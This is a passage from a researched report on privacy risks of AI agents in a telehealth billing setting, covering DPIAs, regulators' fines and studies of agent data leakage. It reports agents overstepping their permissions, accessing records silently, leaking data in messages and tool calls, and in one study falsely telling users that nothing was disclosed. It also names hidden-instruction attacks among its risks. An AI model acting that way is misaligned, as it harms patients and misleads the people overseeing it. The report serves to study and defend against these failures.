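| The email reaches the wrong person | Likelihood medium, severity high | The application takes the address from the patient's account | Likelihood low, severity high |
| The text reveals a diagnosis or another patient's case | Likelihood medium, severity high | The company fixes the wording, and the model writes none of it | Likelihood very low, severity high |
| The amount is wrong | Likelihood medium, severity low | The application copies the amount from the payment service's confirmation | Likelihood low, severity low |
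| A hidden instruction triggers or alters an email | Likelihood medium, severity high | Two models divide the work, and the wording is fixed | Likelihood very low, severity high |
| Somebody else sees the notification | Likelihood medium, severity medium | The sender's name and subject line do not mention health | Likelihood low, severity medium |

The decision is to approve the tool on two conditions. The company must test the address lookup and the fixed wording before launch, and a member of staff must read any email that contains text written by the model.

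*Review:* when the wording, the host or the model changes, when the agent gains a tool, or after any misdirected email.

The ratings need definitions, and the template has a field for them. Test results can help, but a small test can miss disclosures that would occur in regular use. Suppose the company had let the model write the emails, run 600 test complaints and found no diagnosis in any email. If the true rate of disclosure is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^600, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/600, or 0.5%. The test therefore rules out only rates higher than about 0.5% with 95% confidence. At 2,000 emails a month, a rate of 0.5% would mean ten disclosures a month, which the company could not call "very low". With fixed wording, the model has no place to write the diagnosis, so the rating does not depend on a sample.

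### How FC Barcelona's assessment failed

A completed form does not always count as a DPIA. The AEPD fined Fútbol Club Barcelona €500,000 over its assessment of a system for updating members' details. The case did not involve AI agents, but an agent's owner could easily make the same mistakes. In March 2023 the club began asking its roughly 143,000 members to update their details. Those who did so online scanned an identity document and took a selfie, and software compared the two faces. They could also record their voices. The club suspended the process after a member complained. The decision is dated 18 December 2025, according to Diego Fierro Rodríguez's Spanish commentary *El ilícito uso de la biometría para el censo del FC Barcelona*, and the AEPD published it in March 2026.

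The club had written an assessment before the launch, rating 14 of 17 risk categories low and the other three negligible, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*. The AEPD found the document "clearly defective". The assessment listed a photograph among the data but not the facial measurements that the software extracted from it. The billing agent's owner would make the same mistake by listing "patient messages" without mentioning the health details and card numbers that patients put in them.

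The AEPD also objected that the club's low ratings did not reflect how sensitive biometric data is. The club's proportionality assessment assumed that it would compare faces, although some members had proved their identity in person. A DPIA for the billing agent would be just as circular if it assumed that the model reads the patient's file. It should compare that design with a narrow lookup and with an ordinary refund form that uses no language model.

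FC Barcelona had asked members for consent, but *Spanish AEDP v FC Barcelona*, on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, explains that consent does not remove the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The AEPD dropped a separate charge about special category data, so the fine concerned only the DPIA. The fine was 5% of the €10 million ceiling that the AEPD used, partly because the club had acted negligently rather than deliberately and had stopped the process on its own initiative.

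The consequences can be heavier. The law firm CMS reports that the AEPD fined Aena, which runs Spanish airports, €10,043,002 because its DPIA did not show that facial recognition was necessary and proportionate. The AEPD also suspended the processing of biometric data until Aena had carried out a proper DPIA. For a company that used an agent for billing, such a suspension might do more harm than the fine. Both cases concern biometrics and come from one authority, so other regulators might judge an agent's DPIA differently. But an incomplete list of data and a circular argument would be faults in any DPIA.

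### Assessing a system whose steps vary

The AEPD notes that the same input can lead an agent to take different steps. This is also a problem for a DPIA, because the company writes it before the processing starts. The DPIA might describe a typical complaint and miss the unusual ones, where harm is more likely.

Article 35(11) requires a DPIA to be reviewed at least when the risk changes, the EDPB's template lists such a change among the reasons for a DPIA, and the AI Act's assessment must also be kept up to date. These reviews can account for changes the company makes, such as connecting a document converter, but not for an agent that takes different steps on two identical complaints in the same afternoon, because nothing has changed between them to prompt a review.

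For that kind of variation, the company can assess the limits on the agent's behaviour instead of the route it takes. The DPIA could state that the agent may call only the five listed tools, with the listed fields and destinations, and at most ten times per complaint. The AEPD recommends hard step limits of this kind. If the software enforces the limits, the statement is true of every run, and the order of the calls matters much less. This approach fails wherever the model writes free text, because capping the number of searches does not limit what each search reveals. Fixed formats therefore make an agent easier to assess as well as safer.

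Some changes also happen without the company deciding on them. A provider may replace a model without changing its name, or patients may start attaching photographs of their skin to billing complaints. The company would miss both if it reviewed its assessment only when somebody reported a change. It can look for such changes by rerunning a fixed set of test complaints every week and by checking its traces for new file types, longer runs or more blocked calls. The AEPD recommends this kind of testing, known as golden testing, and tight control over updates.

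After a minor software update, the company could rerun the tests and record the result in the version history. Reviewing the whole DPIA every time would be impractical, and staff would soon do it carelessly. The company would reopen parts 3 and 4 if a tool's score rose or the agent began handling a new kind of data. The threshold for reopening them is a matter of judgement, and the company should write it into the DPIA before launch, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep a working agent running.

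## Controlled experiments: how often agents take or pass on too much, and what reduces it

A DPIA needs likelihood ratings, but a few hundred test complaints can only rule out fairly high rates of disclosure. Researchers have run much larger tests with invented records and tasks, and several also checked whether an agent still does its job with a safeguard in place.

### Opening records the task does not need

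In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) tested whether medical agents look up patients' identities without a reason. They generated 100 synthetic patient records and gave each agent three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers. The third returned names, addresses, insurance numbers and other identifiers, and its description included an instruction to use it only when a task required them. Of the nine tasks, four required identifiers (for example, finding a record number) and five did not (for example, staging kidney disease).

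Every identifier was a unique invented value, so software could search for it in the final answer. The researchers counted a silent access when an agent called the identity tool but none of the values appeared in its answer. They varied the privacy instructions and the wording of the request, from a plain question to messages that pressed the model for more data. They ran 374,000 trials across five models.

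On tasks that needed no identifiers, DeepSeek V4 Pro called the identity tool in 24.4% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%. These averages depend heavily on the mix of request wordings, since six of the seven pushed the model towards the tool. With a plain request, the three models called it in only 0.3% to 1.3% of trials. The strictest written policy reduced the overall rates to between 1.3% and 6.7%. Even then, 48% to 93% of the unneeded calls left no identifier in the answer, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed them. The extra data did not clearly improve the answers.

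Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 never made an unneeded call, but under one of the written privacy instructions it skipped 15.4% of the identity lookups that tasks required. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made almost no unneeded calls unless instructed to gather everything, which raised the rate to 20.9%. The researchers ran these two models only once, so the comparison with the other three is rough.

They then tested three kinds of gate that judge each tool call before it runs. Each gate judged the same 1,356 unneeded and 3,832 needed calls, which DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy.

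| What decides | Unneeded calls let through | Needed calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, asked again | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

The fixed rule could not fail, because it used the researchers' own labels. The other gates received the definition of necessity behind those labels, so a gate without that definition would probably do worse. Still, the telehealth company knows that its agent handles billing, so it can use a fixed rule and not give the agent a tool that returns the whole file.

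Agents can also overstep when nobody pressures them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes 648 tasks that an agent could complete within its permissions, each with a tempting shortcut outside them. In one, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email has the contact details it needs but also searches a manager's mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks and overstepped in 57% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs but completed only 27% of the tasks, and a model that does little has few chances to overstep. Overstepping was usually avoidable, since for 86% of the tasks analysed at least one run succeeded without it.

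Those rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Their software accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, which selects for tasks where models tend to take shortcuts. When people checked 20 tasks, they judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. The benchmark is better evidence that capable models will use access they don't need than of how often they do so.

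### Messages between agents and tool arguments

Splitting an agent in two, as the payment-card council recommends, creates a new place for data to leak. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured this leakage with 1,000 invented scenarios from health care, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ran each scenario both with one agent and with two, a coordinator and a worker. They counted a leak whenever a field the task didn't need appeared in a place they checked.

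| Place | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Tool arguments (100 scenarios per model) | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |

With two agents, the final output leaked less often, but in 41.7% of runs there was a leak in a message or the shared memory and none in the final output. In health care the figure was 62.4%. This is not evidence against the divided billing agent described earlier, because its first model can pass on only a reason code, while the agents in the experiment could write anything to each other.

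In one set of tests, a filter on the final output cut leaks there from 48% to 1% but left the rate for messages and memory at 31%. In a separate trial with 120 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to messages and memory, and leaks there fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some tasks required the agents to share what the filter removed.

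These rates are uncertain. Messages leaked in 68.8% of runs overall but in only 28% to 35% of smaller tests without attacks. The paper attributes the difference to the attacks included in half of the scenarios, but its own breakdown of the main experiment shows a rate of 69.3% without any attack. The models also date from 2024. The finding that messages leaked more often than final outputs is more reliable, because it held for all five models and in all four fields.

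### Rewriting a call before it leaves

The data in tool arguments matters most when the tool belongs to another company. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave three models 20 everyday requests containing personal details. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls included sensitive data that the tool didn't need. When the instructions told the models to include as little personal data as possible, the figure fell to 36% for GPT-4o but only to 76% for Llama 3.3.

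Their software, ToolMinimize, sits between the agent and its tools and handles each call in four steps.

1. **Classify.** It searches the arguments for ten categories of sensitive data, using patterns and lists such as the names of specialist hospitals.
2. **Score.** It calculates a privacy cost for the call.
3. **Analyse.** It reads the tool's description to decide which fields the tool needs and in how much detail.
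4. **Rewrite.** It deletes a value, makes it less precise, replaces it with a harmless substitute or shortens it.

The privacy cost adds up the sensitive items found in the call:

*cost* = Σ (*S* × *E* × *N*)

*S* is the item's sensitivity, from 1 for vague context to 4 for health data, financial data and direct identifiers. *E* is exposure: 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device, 0.5 for a remote service of the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company with a data processing agreement and 1.0 for one without. *N* is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does.

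In the paper's example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist's office, and the agent sends the weather service the name and full address of a cancer hospital. The software flags the hospital's name (health data, 4), the street address (location, 3) and the postcode (location, 3). The service has no agreement and needs only a city, so the score is (4 × 1 × 1) + (3 × 1 × 1) + (3 × 1 × 1) = 10. The software changes the location to "New York, NY", which reduces the score to 0.

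The same calculation would apply to the billing agent's refund request. If the model wrote "dermatology" in an optional comment to the payment service, which has an agreement, the score would be 4 × 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, and ToolMinimize would delete the comment. The customer reference would add nothing to the score, because the refund requires it.

The formula works poorly for email because the body is a required field, so the basic version treats everything in it as necessary. All 18 email and message calls in one set of 73 scored 0, whatever they disclosed. An optional extra step uses GPT-4o to check whether the task needs each item, then removes any it doesn't need. This takes about 800 milliseconds per call instead of about 2 and sends the data to one more company. For the billing agent, fixed wording would solve the same problem without another model.

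ToolMinimize reduced the average cost by 89%, from 4.10 to 0.46, across 307 calls that real models generated. The reduction covers only data that ToolMinimize detected. Its basic detector found 43.5% of direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and adding a language-processing tool raised that to 73.9%. ToolMinimize also needlessly rewrote two of 20 harmless calls.

All 307 rewritten calls kept a valid format and the fields that Li and Xu considered necessary, but a valid call can still fail to do its task. When they ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 gave an equivalent result. The four failures were map requests from which the software had removed the address. In 50 scenarios written in the style of another benchmark, only 60% kept everything they needed. Blocking would have been far more disruptive, since a rule that stopped every call carrying highly sensitive data to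 an outside tool let only 3% of the test scenarios through.

*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) tested a gate that can also ask the user. For each value in a call, the gate checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it and whether the recipient should have it. It then sends the value, removes it or holds it for confirmation. The test used four newer models and 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and health care. On the standard tasks, the rate of unauthorised release, meaning values sent that the agent should have withheld or confirmed first, fell from 0.84 to 0.09.

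A privacy instruction alone reduced unauthorised releases even further, but the agents then completed about 75% of the standard tasks instead of 97%. With ArguShield they still completed 97% if the user approved every request, and 93% if the user refused every request. The gate asked the user about roughly one value in five, and Fu and Fu did not test it with real people, who might approve without reading. Removing the check on the recipient increased unauthorised releases more than removing either of the other two checks, which supports the AEPD's advice to keep a catalogue of approved services.

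### Checking a run against a written policy

ToolMinimize and ArguShield assess what a task needs, whereas AudAgent, the software presented in *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025), checks whether an agent follows a privacy policy.

1. Four language models read the policy. For each type of data, they extract how the company collects it, what it uses it for, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. The software keeps a type of data only if at least three models found it.
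2. While the agent runs, Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector of personal data, searches its messages and tool calls on the user's own machine.
3. AudAgent labels each item it finds with its source, its recipient and the time since collection. It also marks whether the item is relevant to the task.
4. It matches specific terms to the policy's general ones, so that an email address counts as contact information.
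5. A small state machine for each type of data follows the item from collection to use to disclosure. If the policy doesn't allow the next step, AudAgent raises an alert or blocks the call.

In one test, a user who had added a rule against giving personal email addresses to outside tools asked an agent running on Claude to find more contact details for a friend. AudAgent detected the agent sending the friend's email address to a web search tool. In another test, Zheng and colleagues asked four agents to handle a US Social Security number. All four refused to put it into a web search, but only the GPT-4o agent refused to process it with any tool. None of the four providers' privacy policies explicitly protected Social Security numbers, so the researchers added a rule that blocks them.

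Detection is the weak point here too. Presidio found 75% of the personal data in one set of 100 prompts and 52% in another set of 100 samples. The checks added at most about half a second to each task.

AudAgent's test for purpose is also very loose. It treats data as relevant if the data appears again later in the run, for instance in a tool call. If the billing agent copied "dermatology" into a refund comment, the copying itself would make the word relevant. AudAgent would flag the comment only if the company's policy did not list the payment service as a recipient of health data. It is therefore better at finding unlisted recipients than excessive detail.

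### DLP filters, residency and deletion

No 2026 study seems to have tested a complete commercial DLP product, with its policies and gateways, on a working agent. Li and Xu tested the detection part, running Presidio and the detection services of AWS and Google Cloud on 73 agent calls. These three tools found between 3.3 and 4.7 sensitive items per call, compared with 6.3 for ToolMinimize's basic detector. More detections aren't always better, because some lead to needless rewrites.

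*AgentLeak* offers stronger evidence, from 1,000 text segments. Pattern matching and name recognition together found only 18% of the leaks, because models had mostly paraphrased the data. Adding a language model as judge raised this to 93%. A company that relies on patterns can therefore expect to catch card numbers much more often than descriptions of an illness. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists exact matching among the defences to compare with its own monitor, but it tested that monitor on only 12 synthetic sessions.

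Tests of residency controls seem to be missing. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which concerns financial systems, observes that classifications of agent threats mostly ignore residency because they treat the model as a fixed resource and not as a server in a particular country. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that sends charts and figures to a less capable model hosted in Canada because the main provider's image service did not meet Canadian residency requirements. The example shows how a team can design for residency, but not how often such routing fails. Researchers could test the company's own gate with mixed records and tools in several regions, but they could not see a provider's internal fallback routes in the same way.

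Deletion has received more attention. In June, Lahjouji and Colaco found that none of the mechanisms they surveyed deletes data already written to an agent's memory or index. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, found that most research on forgetting concerns a model's weights, not the notes an agent keeps. Three benchmarks followed in October.

- *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) gives an agent a private code, lets it write a summary and then deletes the original message. The summary can still reveal the code in a later session.
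- *MemCut* (2026) tests 456 invented secrets on five memory designs and four models. A secret can survive in related notes even after the message that disclosed it is gone.
- *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests whether memory systems honour deletion requests, using invented user profiles. A language model grades the answers, and it agreed with human graders on 98% of 100 sampled items.

The second problem is harder for the telehealth company than the first. If it records the sources of each summary, it can find every summary based on the Seville patient's complaint. But if it deletes a note about her dermatology appointment and keeps two others, about a prescription cream and a skin clinic's invoice, those two together still suggest the diagnosis. The company avoids this if it lets the agent store only a language preference.

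### What each study counts as a leak

The studies agree that checking the final answer is a poor way to find leaks. Those that examined tool arguments found unneeded data in most calls or scenarios when agents had no safeguards. The rates are not comparable across studies because the studies count different things.

| Study | What counts | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A call to the identity tool when the task needs no identifiers | How many of the returned fields a legitimate task needed |
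| Cao and colleagues | A call on the task's list of prohibited calls | Excess that nobody put on the list |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | A field the task doesn't need, even in a message between two agents of the same company | Whether anyone unauthorised could read it |
| Li and Xu | Unneeded sensitive data in tool arguments | In the basic version, anything inside a required field |
| Fu and Fu | A value sent without the confirmation it needed, or one the agent should have withheld | Final answers, memory and messages between agents |
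| Zheng and colleagues | Data use that the written policy doesn't allow | Unneeded data that the policy does allow |

The choice of tasks affects the rates as much as the definitions do. Benchmark designers write tasks in which an agent can overshare, because other tasks wouldn't test for it. Li and Xu found sensitive data in nearly every simulated call and say that ordinary use would produce less. An experiment can show that a safeguard reduces leaks on the same tasks, but a company can't predict its own incidents by multiplying a benchmark's rate by its number of complaints.

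Synthetic records are also tidier than real ones. Lee and colleagues could separate identifiers from clinical data, but a doctor's free-text note often mixes them. Their tools answered every request immediately, whereas real systems can deny requests, fail or time out. An agent may then try another route. Models also change quickly, and none of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or other models released in the autumn, which might share less or use access they don't need more skilfully.

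### Would a benchmark leak break the law?

The patient records were invented, so these leaks broke no data protection rule. The same behaviour in a real billing system might break one, but the studies' definitions only partly match the law. Lee and colleagues describe their test of each tool call as stricter than HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, which exempts treatment and works through staff roles. Cao and colleagues linked the excesses they found to legal provisions, most often the GDPR's data minimisation rule, but state that these links do not establish violations.

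| Event in a real billing system | GDPR | HIPAA | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a whole patient file but needs two fields | Probably breaks the limit on unnecessary data | Probably breaks the minimum necessary standard | No breach unless the file contains a card number |
| One of the company's agents sends another an unneeded diagnosis | Probably breaks the same limit | Probably breaks the same standard, but is not a disclosure outside the company if it runs both models itself | No breach |
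| The agent emails a whole record, including a full card number and security code | Probably a breach | A breach of the minimum necessary standard if the record is PHI | A breach if the email lacks strong encryption; keeping the security code in the record after the bank has authorised the payment is a breach in any case |
| The agent sends a bank statement it needs to read to an unlisted converter | A breach, because no contract covers the converter | A presumed breach, because no agreement covers it | Depends on whether the statement shows a full card number |

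The email in the third row comes from an example in *AgentRaft* (2026), which describes software for finding this kind of excess. In the last row, the agent needs to read the statement, so a measure based only on necessity would count no leak, although sending it to the converter is probably the most serious disclosure of the four. ArguShield's check on the recipient could catch it, and so could AudAgent if Presidio recognised the data and the policy didn't mention the converter. A company that uses these benchmarks to test its own agent should therefore add a list of permitted recipients, taken from its contracts, to each task.

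## Evidence from deployed systems: audits, surveys, regulators' files and incidents

Real products are harder to study than test agents, and most public knowledge about them comes from regulators, researchers who audit published tools, and companies' own disclosures.

### The Irish regulator's files

The Irish regulator leads GDPR supervision of many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced in September that it had dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The products included language models, facial recognition and agents. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that by May, AI accounted for a quarter of the regulator's contacts with controllers, and that 79% of those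 AI contacts concerned generative AI.

Transparency, meaning what an organisation tells people about its use of their data, came up in 72% of "decisions" by the supervision staff, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026), although the charts in the regulator's report count recommendations. The other main concern was companies' reliance on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis for training AI. This basis needs no consent, but the company must weigh its interests against those of the people concerned.

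The regulator also told companies that "no amount of post-processing transparency" makes up for failing to inform people beforehand, so even a complete trace could not fix a privacy notice that omitted the model provider.

The 72% figure describes advice rather than violations. The Data Protection Commission's supervision is voluntary and usually starts before a product handles any data, and most cases ended in recommendations. *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, gives the online marketplace Etsy as an example. The regulator was concerned about transparency and retention periods in Etsy's chatbot, and the company added a link to its help centre and an explicit reference to retention.

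Formal penalties are less common. *A Record Breaking Year*, by the law firm William Fry, covers fifteen final decisions. In these, the regulator fined TikTok €530 million and issued reprimands in the other cases where it found an infringement. It fined TikTok for transferring personal data abroad without proper safeguards and failing to inform users about the transfers. The case did not involve agents, but both duties also apply when an agent's tool call sends personal data abroad.

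The files also skew towards large firms. Of the regulator's 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, 498 concerned multinational technology companies and 123 came from the health sector, so the files contain more about the companies that build assistants than about the clinics that use them. The telehealth company would probably not appear in them, because it has no office in the EU. No single authority therefore leads its supervision, and a complaint from Seville would normally go to the AEPD.

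### Private messages and people who never agreed

On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission disclosed that several companies had planned to train their models on private messages obtained through agents or similar tools. They committed not to after talks with the regulator, which considers such training contrary to the GDPR. Several companies also made commitments about special category data, and talks on that subject continue. The regulator did not name the companies or publish the commitments, so outsiders cannot check them. Its statement is good evidence that the plans existed, but not that any such training took place.

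The commitments cover only training. An agent connected to a mailbox can still read messages and send them to its provider, including those from people who never agreed to this.

Suppose the patient in Seville describes her treatment in an email to her brother, who has connected an assistant to his mailbox. She probably doesn't know that the assistant exists. Its provider may now receive her health data, and her brother's acceptance of its terms does not count as her consent. The GDPR generally exempts people acting for purely personal purposes, as her brother does, but not the company that supplies the assistant. The regulator reminds people that they can opt out of AI training, but that is little help to someone who has never heard of the service.

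If a patient connects an assistant to her own mailbox, the assistant can read the telehealth company's refund email. The company can't prevent that, but it can limit what the assistant's provider learns by using fixed wording that omits her appointment. Patients may also write to the billing agent about somebody else, such as a daughter whose appointment they paid for. The company is then the controller of the daughter's data, even though she never contacted it.

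### Published tools and what their makers disclose

Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, compared agent tools with their privacy policies. In May 2024 they collected 119,274 GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, containing 4,592 different Actions, which connect GPTs to outside services.

1. Developers describe in ordinary language each piece of data that an Action takes. A language model sorted these descriptions into types, such as email address or location.
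2. The researchers downloaded the Actions' privacy policies, which they could do for 94% of them, and extracted the sentences about data collection.
3. A language model compared each type of data with those sentences and labelled the disclosure clear, vague, ambiguous, incorrect or omitted.

The privacy policies left out most types of data. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected, although nearly half at least vaguely disclosed more than half of the data they collected. The researchers found no disclosure of health data. One Action collected patients' X-ray images, and its policy could not be opened. Some developers linked to an empty page or to OpenAI's own privacy policy.

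Human reviewers checked 625 items and found that 87% of the labels were correct and about 13% of the inconsistencies reported by the software were wrong. In some cases the software had not recognised that "all user input" covers a search query, so the true share of clear disclosures may be somewhat higher than 5.8%. The sample is more than two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with privacy policies for MCP servers.

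*SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, instead compares tools with their descriptions. The tools are skills, which are packages of instructions and code that a user adds to an assistant. Of the 726 skills collected from public marketplaces and official collections, 563 handled personal data and completed the analysis. The audit software reads a skill without running it and lists every operation on personal data: reading, inferring, saving, sending or deleting. A language model then judges whether each operation fits the skill's stated purpose and the usual expectations for that kind of data.

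The software flagged at least one operation in 307 of the 563 skills (54.5%). Most flags concerned data beyond what the description covered (54%) or a recipient that the purpose did not justify (34%). It also flagged 24 of 37 skills that had already passed NVIDIA's security scan. Security scans search for vulnerabilities and malicious code rather than these problems, and these skills had no attacker behind them.

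The 54.5% figure is sensitive to small errors because the average skill contained 39 operations and one flag was enough to count it. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of operations at random, it would flag about 55% of skills of that size (1 − 0.98^39) even if none had a fault. Random errors can't explain the whole result, since flagged skills averaged seven flags each, but the share of operations flagged, 9.7%, is a better guide to how common the problem is.

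Three doctoral students checked 311 operations, and the software agreed with them 83% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. But most operations were acceptable, so raters who judged operations acceptable at the same rates would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 between the software and the students and 0.48 among the students. The software's flags are best used as a list of operations for a person to review.

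*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) reports a much lower figure. A language model flagged only 18 of 1,293 GPTs (1.4%) for collecting data their functions did not need. The model took each function from the GPT's own instructions, so a developer could justify collecting almost any data by describing a broad function. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues guard against this with a fixed rule that health data, login credentials and information other people shared in confidence must stay on the user's machine unless the skill asks for consent.

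### What MCP servers return

A tool can also disclose data through its output. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the source code of 10,655 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. They found that sensitive values could reach a returned result, an error message or a log in 1,317 of the servers (12.4%).

Data can reach an outside company even if no code in such a server sends it there, because the agent's application passes the result to the model. If the telehealth company's patient-record lookup failed and its error message quoted the patient's name and number, the application would send both to the model provider with every later request in that run. The company should limit what error messages contain as well as which fields a successful lookup returns.

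The 12.4% is not a leak rate for patient data. Yan and colleagues found that 56% of the sensitive items they identified were login credentials, and they did not compare the servers with any privacy policy. A possible path through the code also does not prove that data ever took it.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) describes live tests of 414 servers that were reachable over the internet in July 2026. Of these, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling who may use a service and what they may do. Some may not have needed it because they offered only public data. The sample excludes servers inside company networks, which may be better protected.

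In the same tests, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared between two rounds of measurement three days apart. A company that lists its agents' tools once a year could not keep its data flow maps current at that rate of change. An allowlist works better because it blocks a replacement server until somebody has checked it.

Companies in regulated fields will find little ready-made help. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found that only 1.4% of the software projects it covered deal with security or privacy, and few of those concern finance or medicine. It advises people who use MCP tools with sensitive data to do their own review.

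### Surveys of organisations

No independent survey seems to show how many organisations keep an inventory of their agents, map the agents' data flows or can log their tool calls. *Privacy and AI Trends Report 2026* (2026), apparently published by a privacy vendor with a commercial interest in the result, has the nearest figure. The report tracked AI in 2,400 business systems and found that 63.6% of vendors with AI features named no outside AI subprocessor in their legal documents.

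That figure measures what vendors disclose, not what their customers know. It doesn't show how many vendors are hiding information, because some may run their own models and others may disclose the information elsewhere. The six American chatbot developers in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), for example, spread their rules over a main privacy policy and several other documents.

The academic study *What's on Your Mind?* (2026) covers 25 mental health apps, and the privacy policies of 14 mention sending user data to outside AI providers. Three of the other 11 apps offer a chatbot as their main feature. A user could not tell from those three policies whether an outside company receives the conversations or the app's maker runs the model itself.

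Self-reported answers to a survey of organisations could also mislead. A compliance officer might truthfully say that the company has an inventory of approved agents, while staff use others that the officer has never heard of. A better test would pick ten tool calls from the previous month and ask the organisation to identify the recipient, fields and purpose of each. An organisation that could do this for all ten would have a working trace.

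### Three documented cases

The following cases come from two audits and a regulator's intervention. None is a breach that a company reported.

In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) recorded the network traffic of ten popular browser assistants, extensions that let a language model read and summarise web pages. One of them, Merlin, collected page content and what users typed into web forms. During the audit, its servers received medical records from a university health portal and a Social Security number entered on a US tax agency's website. Merlin also shared users' questions with Google Analytics.

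The unmapped flow ran from the open web page to the assistant's maker. A clinic's data flow map would normally end at the patient's browser, because the clinic isn't involved in what happens there. The clinic could restrict extensions and turn on data loss prevention (DLP) in its staff's browsers, but it has no equivalent control over patients' computers. An employee who used the assistant on patient records would create the same HIPAA problem as the nurse with the personal chatbot account. The product may have changed since the audit.

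The second case is a skill that Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues found in a public marketplace. Its description offers to let users "talk to your Apple Health data", but its instructions tell the assistant to send the user's health question and an access key to an outside company that the description does not name. The researchers flagged 11 of the skill's 25 operations. They did not run the skill, so their evidence is the written instruction, not observed traffic.

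The user could not have learned about the recipient from the skill's description. A list of permitted destinations would have stopped the transfer. A content check might have missed it, because a question such as "Why is my resting heart rate rising?" contains no name or number, although the access key may link it to an account. An organisation could also have found the address by reading the skill's files before installing the skill.

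The third case is the plan to train models on private messages. The unmapped flow was a second use of data the provider already had, so neither a list of destinations nor a check on outgoing data would have detected it. A purpose limit in the provider's own systems could have prevented it, and a business customer could have insisted on a contract that bars training. It was actually the regulator that stopped the plan. Regulatory intervention was probably the only control available to the people who had written the messages, since they had no contract with the provider.

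### Why incidents are under-reported

Organisations can report only the breaches they notice. The GDPR requires controllers to record every personal data breach, including those they need not report, and Arthur Cox notes that the Irish regulator has begun checking whether they do. The results should give a better idea of how many breaches go unreported.

Agents may widen that gap. In one laboratory study, *AgentTell* (2026), 34.5% of the sessions with a leak ended with the agent wrongly assuring the user that it had disclosed nothing. A company that relied on its agents' own accounts would have recorded none of those leaks. Individuals are in a weaker position because, as Zheng and colleagues observe, they have no effective way to check in real time whether an agent follows its stated policy.

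The absence of a reported incident is weak evidence that an agent is safe. It is somewhat stronger if the company logs every tool call and somebody reviews the logs.

### Deployed tools and laboratory rates

Both the audits and the experiments show that unneeded data moves during ordinary work, without any attacker, though at very different rates. The recipient matters in both. An unjustified recipient caused a third of the flags on skills, and in Fu and Fu's tests of their gate, ArguShield, removing the recipient check weakened the gate most.

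| Source | What the researchers judged | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Xu's experiment | Tool calls that models wrote | 81% to 88% |
| Yan and colleagues | Source code of MCP servers | 12.4%, as a possible leak |
| Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues | Data operations in skills | 9.7% |
| *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* | Data that GPTs collect | 1.4% of GPTs |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, since Li and Xu used requests that contained personal details. The larger reason is probably that the audits covered what a tool is built to do, while the experiment covered what a model sent to it. A search tool that asks only for a search phrase would pass an audit, even if a model later put personal data in the phrase. The low audit rates therefore don't show that the experiments overstate the problem. An organisation needs to check the tool before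 connecting it and the calls afterwards.

Public evidence is thinnest on whether safeguards work in practice. The experiments compared the same agents with and without a gate, but no company seems to have published such a comparison for an agent in regular use. The telehealth company could make one cheaply. It could run its software gate in log-only mode for a month, have staff review a random sample of the calls, and repeat the review after the gate starts blocking. Both samples should include calls the gate allowed or would have allowed, because the gate's own log does not show what it missed.
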